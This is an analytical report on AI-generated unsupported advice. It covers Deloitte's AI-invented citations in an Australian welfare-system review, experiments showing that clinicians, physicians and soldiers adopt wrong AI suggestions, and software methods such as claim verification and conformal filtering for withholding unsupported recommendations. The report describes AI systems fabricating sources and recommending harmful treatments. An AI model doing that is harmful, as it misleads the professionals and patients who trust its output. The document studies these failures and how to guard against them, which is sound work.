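In a well-documented case of false support for compliance advice, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the software behind its Targeted Compliance Framework. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the framework as a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report, which recommended improvements to the system, in July 2025.

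The next month a journalist told the department (DEWR) that some of the report's sources did not exist, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Emails the department later released show that Deloitte initially planned to tell the press that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that only a few titles were wrong. A line-by-line check then flagged dozens of citations. Many had small errors, such as a wrong date, but one referred to sections of social security law that do not exist. The journalist also found that the report attributed a judge's quotation to paragraphs that were not in the court's order.

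In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse the system's code. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff had also used AI tools to shorten a court case summary and complete the citations. They had checked the results but missed some errors.

In September DEWR warned Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the "credibility of the analysis and recommendations", and asked for the final payment back. Deloitte sent a corrected report and replied that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, according to correspondence released by DEWR. It refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract (Australian Greens, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*). DEWR later also said that the recommendations were unchanged, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian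 govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the report needed further correction in February 2026.

Deloitte can reasonably argue that its recommendations still hold. If its staff used AI on the citations only after completing the analysis, the invented sources cannot have led to the recommendations. The reviewers had also examined code and documents and interviewed people, and the false citations do not change what they found. But if so, the cited works were never the real basis for the advice, although readers would naturally have assumed they were. The argument also depends on Deloitte's account of events, and its first account was wrong.

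The replacement citations also give reason for doubt. Deloitte suggested replacing a non-existent article about social security and the regulation of behaviour with a real article by the same author about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. A source found afterwards can support a claim, but this one is about a different subject.

Whether a recommendation still stands depends on what else supports it. The code and the law can themselves support advice to correct code that departs from the law. Advice to build the system from separate modules has weaker support. According to the journalist, Deloitte had justified it with an article by Terry Carney that argued against excessive conditions on welfare, and had cited the article under the wrong title. Deloitte replied that the conflict was largely academic, because a modular system would make it easier to include human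 review. That may be a good reason to use modules, but readers have to judge it as Deloitte's own argument.

Other evidence supports the general conclusion that the system needed repair. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated whether officials had lawfully cancelled people's payments. The government paused parts of the framework over concerns about unlawful cancellations and planned to restore it gradually from 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*. This evidence does not show that each of Deloitte's proposed remedies was sound. To show that, Deloitte could have listed the evidence left for each recommendation after removing the false sources, but its letter to DEWR only listed the corrections and reaffirmed the recommendations.

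## Whether professionals catch unsupported recommendations

Deloitte's staff checked the citations that AI had completed and still missed some errors. Researchers can measure how common such failures are by giving professionals some bad advice and counting how often they follow it. They also need to count how often professionals reject good advice, because a doctor who ignored everything the software wrote would avoid its mistakes but get no benefit from it.

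### 1,469 patient visits in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics provide some of the most detailed evidence from real practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines an early version of AI Consult that Penda's clinicians used from July to September 2024. This version had no coloured alerts. The clinician clicked a button, and GPT-4o replied with several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits, comparing the clinician's notes before the advice with the final record.

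The panel judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 visits (99%) but found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 agreed with them and still contained a harmful recommendation.

This is possible because the guideline rating covered the whole response and included responses that "mostly" agreed. Several paragraphs of sound advice could therefore include one unsuitable drug, and unsuitable drugs were the most common problem (54 cases). Advice can also follow the guideline for one disease when the patient has another. In 37 cases the model left out a critical possible diagnosis. In one of the panel's examples of poor reasoning, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Advice on appendicitis could match the guideline and still endanger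 her if the cause was a pregnancy outside the womb.

Clinicians adopted the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42, so it reached the final record. Helpful advice led them to remove a risk from their original notes in 118 cases, fully in 67 and partly in 51. (The study's abstract describes all 118 as fully removed, but the detailed results do not.) In another 362 cases, the model gave helpful advice about a risk and the clinician did not act on it. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 22% of the helpful advice, though these counts suggest about 25% (118 of 480). By either figure, harmful advice was more than twice as likely as helpful advice to end up in the record.

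Clinicians may not have found the harmful advice more convincing. They left their notes unchanged in 917 visits (62%). A helpful correction counted as followed only if the clinician changed something, whereas harmful advice often required no change. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician who never read the response would have appeared to follow that advice. The 58% therefore probably overstates how often the software misled clinicians, although an endorsement may still discourage them from reconsidering.

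The seriousness of the harm is also uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

Penda's later trial suggests that clinicians ignoring good advice is the larger problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 responses that had triggered a red alert and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 visits. They rated only 82 responses neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved sound advice.

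### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

Doctors might notice a model's mistake once they see what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, two experiments published in PLOS Digital Health. The participants, 223 people who said they were physicians, treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels made no difference to recovery. After each decision, the participants learned whether the patient had recovered.

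| | Drug that worked (105 physicians) | Drug that did nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' effectiveness rating, "high" and "low" patients | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |

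When the drug worked, the false labels led physicians to treat "low sensitivity" patients less often. If they had treated these patients as often as the others, about five more in every 30 would have recovered. When the drug did nothing, the physicians' choices made that harder to see because they left few untreated patients for comparison. A typical physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 recover, which made the drug look effective. About five of the roughly seven untreated patients also recovered, a similar rate.

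Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, had no warning that the AI was untested, and work in a profession that teaches them to follow established systems. These reasons excuse their early decisions better than the ratings they gave after 60 patients. However, no group saw the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments show the influence of labels in general, not of AI specifically. Even without AI, people can come to believe in a useless drug if most patients recover anyway.

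### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had received 20 hours of training that included judging AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

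The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the physicians who received errors were right in about 62% of the flawed cases.

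The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulation that did have a baseline without AI. Wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, so bad advice can be worse than none. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than many real ones. For example, the routine blood tests that models added in the NEJM AI cost study would be hard to catch, because none of them looks wrong on its own.

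Experience helps professionals resist wrong recommendations, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

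Errors did much less damage in a trial of AI for examining lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that only 12 readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The mistakes in this trial came from a real system and were rare, whereas the mammogram study used invented mistakes and made them common. Neither study tested a language model, but their different results show that no single rate of catching errors applies to all professionals and tools.

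### Soldiers and financial staff

The largest military experiment found distrust of AI rather than automation bias. Researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed.

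These results measure willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong target. An officer could distrust the software and still fail to notice that a building in the database had become a school. The extra detail made AI recommendations as acceptable as human ones, which is an improvement only if the recommendations were sound. The participants' decisions also put no lives at risk. In a real war, the opposite attitude was described by Bloomberg's sources, who said some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much.

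Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to testing whether soldiers catch errors. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the algorithm, according to Defense One (2026). West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that this training caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers with no command experience.

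Kahn and colleagues also doubt reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge each target Lavender proposed. They think the approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision, how many errors to tolerate, before any officer looked at a particular target.

Rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

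The financial experiments described earlier are less direct evidence. Greubel and colleagues showed that misleading advice sways even investors who tend to know more about finance, but those participants were choosing funds for themselves, without a bank's review procedures. A bank could test its staff by planting known errors, such as a repealed reporting limit, in drafts for compliance officers to review and counting how many errors they approve.

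### Why people miss errors

Checking takes effort, and most checks find nothing wrong. In Penda's later trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes. A clinician who spent five minutes checking each response would use nearly half that time. If one response in 13 were harmful, as in the earlier study, the clinician would spend over an hour on checks for each harmful response found. Checking is harder when the model gives no basis for its advice, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify.

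A more accurate model can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. If a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch 60% of the mistakes, four get through. If a better model is wrong in only five cases but its users catch 20%, four still get through.

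The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but rushed participants moved further towards the AI's output. The number of cases was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on frequency.

Fluent wording is another plausible cause, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no study that tested it directly. Fluency is not necessary, since the mammogram study and the PLOS experiments found large effects with only a category or a label. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong advice in polished and in clumsy prose.

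Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, suggests that doctors should form their own opinion before they see the model's. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A study of skin disease also shows that answering first does not protect doctors completely.

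### Sources, track records and warnings

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease on their own. Each physician then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system, along with the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so CORA did more good than harm unless the harm of losing a right answer is nearly five times the benefit of correcting a wrong one.

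The benefit and the danger both went with citations that looked convincing:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

No passage could have established a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug could seem to. Even though the physicians read and rated the passages, they had trouble distinguishing one on the right subject from one that established the answer.

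The study does not prove that citations caused the physicians to give in. Physicians already persuaded by an answer might have judged its sources generously, and the physician was right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions. Every physician saw citations, so the study also cannot show whether CORA would have helped as much without them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would present right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. The same design could test whether a label such as "low-quality evidence" makes physicians check more carefully.

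Other kinds of explanation have not reliably helped. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Telling users when a system tends to fail is more promising. In a study of 272 people, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) compared five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Showing users the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its record on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The abstract does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the result may not carry over fully to medicine.

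A local record is more useful because an overall average can hide poor accuracy for some patients. Suppose a model is right for 45% of patients who take many drugs and 95% of other patients. If a tenth of all patients take many drugs, the model's overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who sees only that figure has no reason to be more careful with the patients for whom the model is usually wrong. But a developer needs enough similar cases with known outcomes to provide a local record, and there may not be enough for a rare disease.

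A warning from other models also helped in a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a score averaged from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, but the study of 272 people suggests that the traffic light accounted for most of the improvement. The traffic light might work less well on natural errors, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistake, whereas an error planted in one model's answer doesn't appear in the others.

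Another option is to show no prediction when the system is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which people miss a real problem.

### Consequences for the four views

The evidence weakens but does not refute the view that a qualified reader is enough protection. The physicians in Chanda's study adopted 64% of the correct answers that contradicted their own and 35% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, a tool is worth having if at least 36% of its contested suggestions are right, according to the formula for the average value of a suggestion and ignoring the time spent checking. If a bad suggestion does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold rises to 69%. CORA was right in 78% of such disagreements. Professional judgement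 can therefore make a good tool useful, but is not enough to make a poor one safe when mistakes are very harmful.

People who judge advice by its results can point to CORA's large gain in accuracy and to the sound advice that Penda's clinicians ignored. They would have to measure how people and software perform together, because a model's accuracy alone does not show what users will do with its advice. They would also have to report results separately for cases where the model is wrong, since average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch.

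A summary-only rule would have kept harmful recommendations out of the Kenyan records, but it might also have prevented many of the 118 cases in which clinicians reduced a risk in their own notes. It also would not have stopped the mistakes in the PLOS experiments, where describing a patient as "highly sensitive to the treatment" changed who received the drug, even though the description recommended nothing.

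The skin-disease study gives supporters of an evidence rule a reason not to rely on displayed sources alone. A busy professional who has to judge whether a passage supports the advice may trust it just because the citation is on the right topic. The rule would protect patients better if another person or program checked that the source justifies the recommendation before the professional sees either.

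## Building systems that withhold unsupported recommendations

If busy professionals have trouble judging whether a source justifies a recommendation, software could check this before they see the recommendation. Researchers have built most of the parts such software needs, but they have usually tested each part separately, and more often on factual claims than on recommendations.

### One draft answer from start to finish

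Suppose a surgeon asks a model to summarise a patient's record and the evidence on preventing clots after her hip replacement. The patient is 66, has osteoarthritis and takes tablets for high blood pressure. The model drafts four sentences, and the last two are recommendations the surgeon didn't request.

The software retrieves current sources, in this case the patient's record, the CRISTAL report, later trials and the Arthroplasty Society of Australia's advice. It splits the draft into claims and marks each as descriptive or prescriptive. For each claim, it checks whether a passage in the sources supports it, labels it with the strength of the evidence and checks whether the evidence applies to this patient. It then releases the claim, rewords it as an option or withholds it.

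| Claim in the draft | Type | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In CRISTAL, 3.45% of patients on aspirin and 1.82% on enoxaparin had symptomatic clots." | Descriptive | The trial report gives these figures | Release |
| "She has never had a clot." | Descriptive | Her record agrees | Release |
| "She should take enoxaparin." | Prescriptive | The trial included patients like her, but the society also accepts aspirin at routine risk | Reword |
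| "She should stop her blood-pressure tablets the day before." | Prescriptive | No retrieved passage mentions this | Withhold |

The software might replace the third claim with: "Enoxaparin and aspirin are both options. In one large trial, fewer patients on enoxaparin had clots, mainly below the knee. Smaller trials found no significant difference." It should also report that it found nothing about the blood-pressure tablets. If it deleted the sentence about them without comment, the surgeon would not know there was a question to look up.

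### Finding current sources

Retrieval software cuts documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and fetches the passages with the closest numbers. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. The system fetches 20 passages from technical manuals and uses a slower, more precise model to compare each with the question. It then discards poor matches and gives the language model at most five passages.

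*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three ways developers can add citations. The model can cite sources as it writes, look for sources after writing the answer, or answer only from a chosen set of passages. Looking for sources afterwards carries the same risk as Deloitte's citations, because a source found later was not the reason for the advice.

Advice can match a passage in a real guideline word for word and still be out of date, because the guideline has been superseded. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used language models to turn differences between successive guideline versions into 721 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% of the time, and one of two invented alternatives 3% of the time. Most of its wrong choices had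 once been right, so a doctor who trained a few years ago might not notice them. Search tools changed accuracy by anywhere from a 3% loss to a 14% gain, depending on the system.

Web search is most useful where medical advice has changed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on patient scenarios drawn from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. Web search raised the share of treatment plans and other answers that followed the reference by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by 4.6 points on recently updated advice. The models did much better when given the relevant guidance directly, and better with a condensed excerpt than with the full text.

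A hospital can improve on an open web search by keeping its own library of guidelines, removing each one when a new version replaces it, and giving the model only the relevant part. The software still has to find that part, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found that this was harder when a patient's symptoms did not point to a particular disease.

### Telling advice from description

Software that holds advice to a stricter standard than facts has to recognise advice. This is fairly easy in guidelines, because the panels that write them use standard wording. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes a program that keeps a sentence as a drug recommendation only if it names a group of patients and an action, and contains directive words such as "recommend", "consider", "should" and "may". The same rule would miss much of the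 advice models write. For example, the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which a model added to a heart patient's notes, names no group of patients and contains none of those words.

The software needs to label whether each claim is prescriptive, separately from its subject. *MedProbeBench* (2026) splits medical guidelines into claims and lists each claim's references and type. The seven types include diagnostic and therapeutic, but they don't show whether a claim tells someone to act. For example, "enoxaparin prevents clots" is about therapy but only describes a drug, while "order an ultrasound" is a diagnostic instruction. If this is unclear, the software should treat the claim as prescriptive, since an unnecessary check does little harm.

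Splitting an answer into separate claims can also create bad advice. If a model writes that surgeons could consider deep brain stimulation after every other treatment has failed, a program that separates the proposal from its condition makes cautious advice reckless. The program should keep a recommendation and its conditions together as one claim.

### Checking each claim against its source

A working link shows only that a page exists. SourceCheckup, a program from 2025, tests whether the sources a model cites support the medical statements in its answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup's results showed valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from retrieval-augmented models. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported statement. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with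 ten statements has only about a 60% chance of being fully supported (0.95¹⁰).

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) separated searching for evidence from judging it. They asked three OpenAI models to assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. Each model answered standard questions, such as whether the trial had assigned patients at random, and explained its answers.

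The software split the trial report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters. For each answer, it ranked the passages by the words they shared with the question, the answer and the explanation, giving rarer words more weight. GPT-5 then read the top five passages, labelled the answer supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and gave a quotation to support the label.

When Liang and colleagues reduced the assessments to two categories, the models agreed with human reviewers 90–98% of the time, but the retrieved passages supported only 60–65% of the models' answers. Many answers therefore seem to have been right without support from those passages, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

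The method probably overstates the problem somewhat. A search by shared words can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. Some correct answers also depend on the report leaving something out, such as how patients were assigned, and no quotation can show an omission. GPT-5 also judged its own answers along with those of the two other models tested, and it gave its own the highest support rate, though only by a small margin.

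A checker does harm when it accepts an unsupported claim and when it rejects a supported one. Suppose the sources support 90 of 100 claims, and the checker classifies both supported and unsupported claims correctly 90% of the time. It will catch nine of the ten unsupported claims but also reject nine supported ones, so half of the claims it rejects will be supported.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared large language models with small entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another. The small models scored claims as well as the large ones or better, using less than a hundredth of the computing power. This makes it more realistic to check every claim in an answer while a patient waits, although the tests used biographies and mathematics problems, not medical advice.

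Software can also correct faulty claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that checks each claim in a medical answer against its source and corrects those that fail. Each correction also needs checking, because a language model may have written it.

### Accurate passages and misleading advice

A claim can match its source and still mislead because the model has left out the surrounding text. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) searched for 13 disputed diagnoses on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. When they entered only the name of the condition, every answer mentioned the dispute. When they asked for its symptoms, 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned the dispute. Only 4–5% of answers about the complications of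 28 medical procedures included how rare the complications were.

In one search, they asked for a recommendation: "should i get double mastectomy". The answer cited a source for the statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. The statement was accurate, but the source also explained that the operation gives no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. A checker that compared the statement with a single sentence from the source would have passed it. To catch the problem, the checker would have to search the rest of the document for anything that could change the decision.

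Evidence can also come from patients who differ from the one being treated. *GUIDE* (2026) compares recommendations by their direction (for or against), the population they cover and the treatment they name. Software could compare a recommendation with a patient's record in the same way. If the woman awaiting a hip replacement already took one of the anticoagulants that ruled out giving patients either drug in CRISTAL, the clot rates in the trial report would still be correct, but the software should withhold the advice to use enoxaparin.

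The checker needs the patient's details to detect advice meant for a different kind of patient. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to grade advice from 1 to 5. In one test, the grader receives only a question, the answer from the model being tested and a recommendation from NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service. In another, on lung cancer, it also receives the patient's profile, so only in that test could it detect such a mismatch.

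Even software that checks how well studies fit a patient may recommend a treatment without evidence specific to that patient. *Brain AI Scientist* (Zhao, Gu and Fang, 2026) describes a system that ranks studies by their quality and by how closely their participants resemble the patient. For a child with autism, the system proposed 37 brain regions that might be involved and kept the 26 that published studies supported. It then listed a kind of neurofeedback, in which patients learn to change their own brain activity, under "Preferred options that can be started now". Its entry for patient-specific evidence read "Not specified; requires clinician review." The system recorded that this evidence was missing but had no rule to withhold the recommendation because of it.

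A system can more easily attach evidence strength to a recommendation when a guideline panel has already rated the evidence. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) describes a database of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents. If such a database includes the ratings, software could copy the rating for each recommendation and choose the wording by rule, for example "should" for a strong recommendation and "could consider" for a weak one. A careful prompt made GPT-5.2 do much the same, but a rule works even when the user forgets to include the prompt.

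### Printing the guideline's own lines

Software can avoid giving invented advice by printing a guideline's text unchanged. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, numbered the lines of clinical guidelines and asked a model to return only the numbers of the lines that answered a question. A simple program then printed those lines. The model could choose the wrong lines, but it could not make up a dose or turn "consider" into "should".

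The tests covered 96 questions about short hospital protocols, 50 about longer hospital guidelines (mainly for cancer patients), and 500 about national guidelines. Selecting lines generally worked better than asking a model to copy the relevant sentences. The selected lines contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. When told to keep only a minimal, safe set of sentences, the model included less irrelevant text but also left out information the reader needed.

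An answer with a high share of matching terms can still be unsafe, because the missing words could be "unless the patient is pregnant". The system also chooses a single guideline before it looks for lines. Ive and colleagues argue that this suits urgent hospital problems, which usually have one main cause. It works less well for patients with several long-term illnesses, because advice for one may conflict with advice for another.

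This method comes close to satisfying both an evidence rule and a summary-only rule. The surgeon would still read a recommendation, but it would be the panel's own, with its original wording and conditions. If no guideline covers the question, the method has no recommendation to show.

### Limiting changes to a prescription

Some researchers let the model compose a recommendation but restrict the changes it can make. Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, designed a system to recommend drugs for Parkinson's disease and tested it on records from a Korean hospital. The model picks out the patient's main symptoms, finds earlier patients who had them and lists the drugs that doctors prescribed for each symptom. It then revises a draft prescription by three rules:

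- keep the patient's current drugs by default
- add a drug only if similar cases strongly support it
- remove a drug only if the notes record a reason, such as a side effect.

Huh and colleagues scored the system by its agreement with the doctors' prescriptions, using a measure called F1. F1 falls when the system adds drugs the doctor did not prescribe or leaves out drugs the doctor did prescribe. The system scored 80.84 out of 100, less than one point above the 80.06 scored by copying the patient's previous prescription. On American hospital records, where prescriptions changed more, the system scored 47.22 and copying scored 40.57.

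The system uses what other doctors did as evidence, which may not be what works. If doctors at the hospital commonly prescribe a drug that does no good, the system will have plenty of evidence for recommending it. Keeping current drugs by default protects patients from needless new ones, but it also keeps them on any unnecessary drugs they already take.

### Conformal filtering

The checkers described so far give each claim a score or a verdict, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough. Conformal filtering sets that cut-off from past answers and limits how often an unsupported claim gets through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for language models.

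Developers start with a set of calibration answers in which people have marked every claim as supported or unsupported. A program gives each claim a score, and the filter keeps only claims that score above the cut-off. For each calibration answer, the developers find the lowest cut-off at which every surviving claim is supported. Suppose an answer has four claims:

| Score | Supported? |
|---|---|
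| 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.60 | No |
| 0.40 | Yes |

The lowest safe cut-off is 0.60. It removes the unsupported claim, but also the sound claim that scored 0.40.

The developers then sort these cut-offs from smallest to largest. With n calibration answers and a target error rate of α, they use the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 99 answers and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they use the 90th smallest cut-off. If that is 0.72, the software deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.72 or less. There is then at least a 90% chance that every claim left in the answer is supported.

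A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is not yet known. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so the filter removes every unsupported claim.

Stricter targets need more data. With 99 calibration answers and a 1% target, k is 99, so the hardest calibration answer sets the cut-off for every answer. With fewer than 99, the only way to guarantee a 1% error rate is to delete everything.

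The guarantee applies to the average case, so the filter can meet its target overall and still fail often for a small group of patients. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and others extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees across subgroups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also describes a guarantee within each group. To use these methods, developers need enough calibration cases from every group, and these are difficult to collect for rare diseases.

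### The cost of filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers. The filter kept most of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for general-knowledge questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems.

In later tests, Chen and colleagues found that strict accuracy targets often left answers empty, which count as correct because they contain no mistakes. When they set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims, accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Adding plausible false claims to the new answers also broke the guarantee. Including similar false claims in the calibration set largely restored it, but left many more answers empty.

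A hospital may therefore need to calibrate again when its model, its patients or even the style of its notes changes. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that models extracting information were not confident enough with official drug labels but too confident with radiology reports. A cut-off chosen for one kind of document would be wrong for the other.

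Developers can also meet a target by lowering the standard. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), researchers first accepted a generated X-ray report only if all its findings matched those in a reference report. Too few reports passed to calibrate the system, so they lowered the requirement to a score of 0.4 out of 1 for agreement on the findings present. They also set target success rates of only 55% and 70%. A guarantee with standards this low may be mathematically sound but of little use to a radiologist.

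Deleting claims one at a time can damage the advice that remains. If a filter keeps "give the drug" but deletes "check her kidneys first", the filtered answer is more dangerous than the draft. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter that keeps claims only if they still make sense together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead describes a method that favours whole answers whose claims score well, and reports more useful results than deletion, especially when claims depend on one another.

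A system can also make a claim less specific, as in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025). This removes little of a fact's value, since "born in Kentucky" is still informative if the town is uncertain. Advice can become useless much sooner. "Have the scan this week" might become "discuss a scan with your doctor", and vague answers like that led models to disagree with the American panel on preventive care.

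Filtering recommendations would also require experts to label past advice as supported or not. The filter's guarantee can be no more reliable than these labels, and the physicians who rated treatment errors in Penda's first study agreed only modestly with one another. If experts disagree about a third of the recommendations, a guarantee that 90% of answers contain only supported advice depends heavily on which expert did the labelling.

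### Training and testing models to abstain

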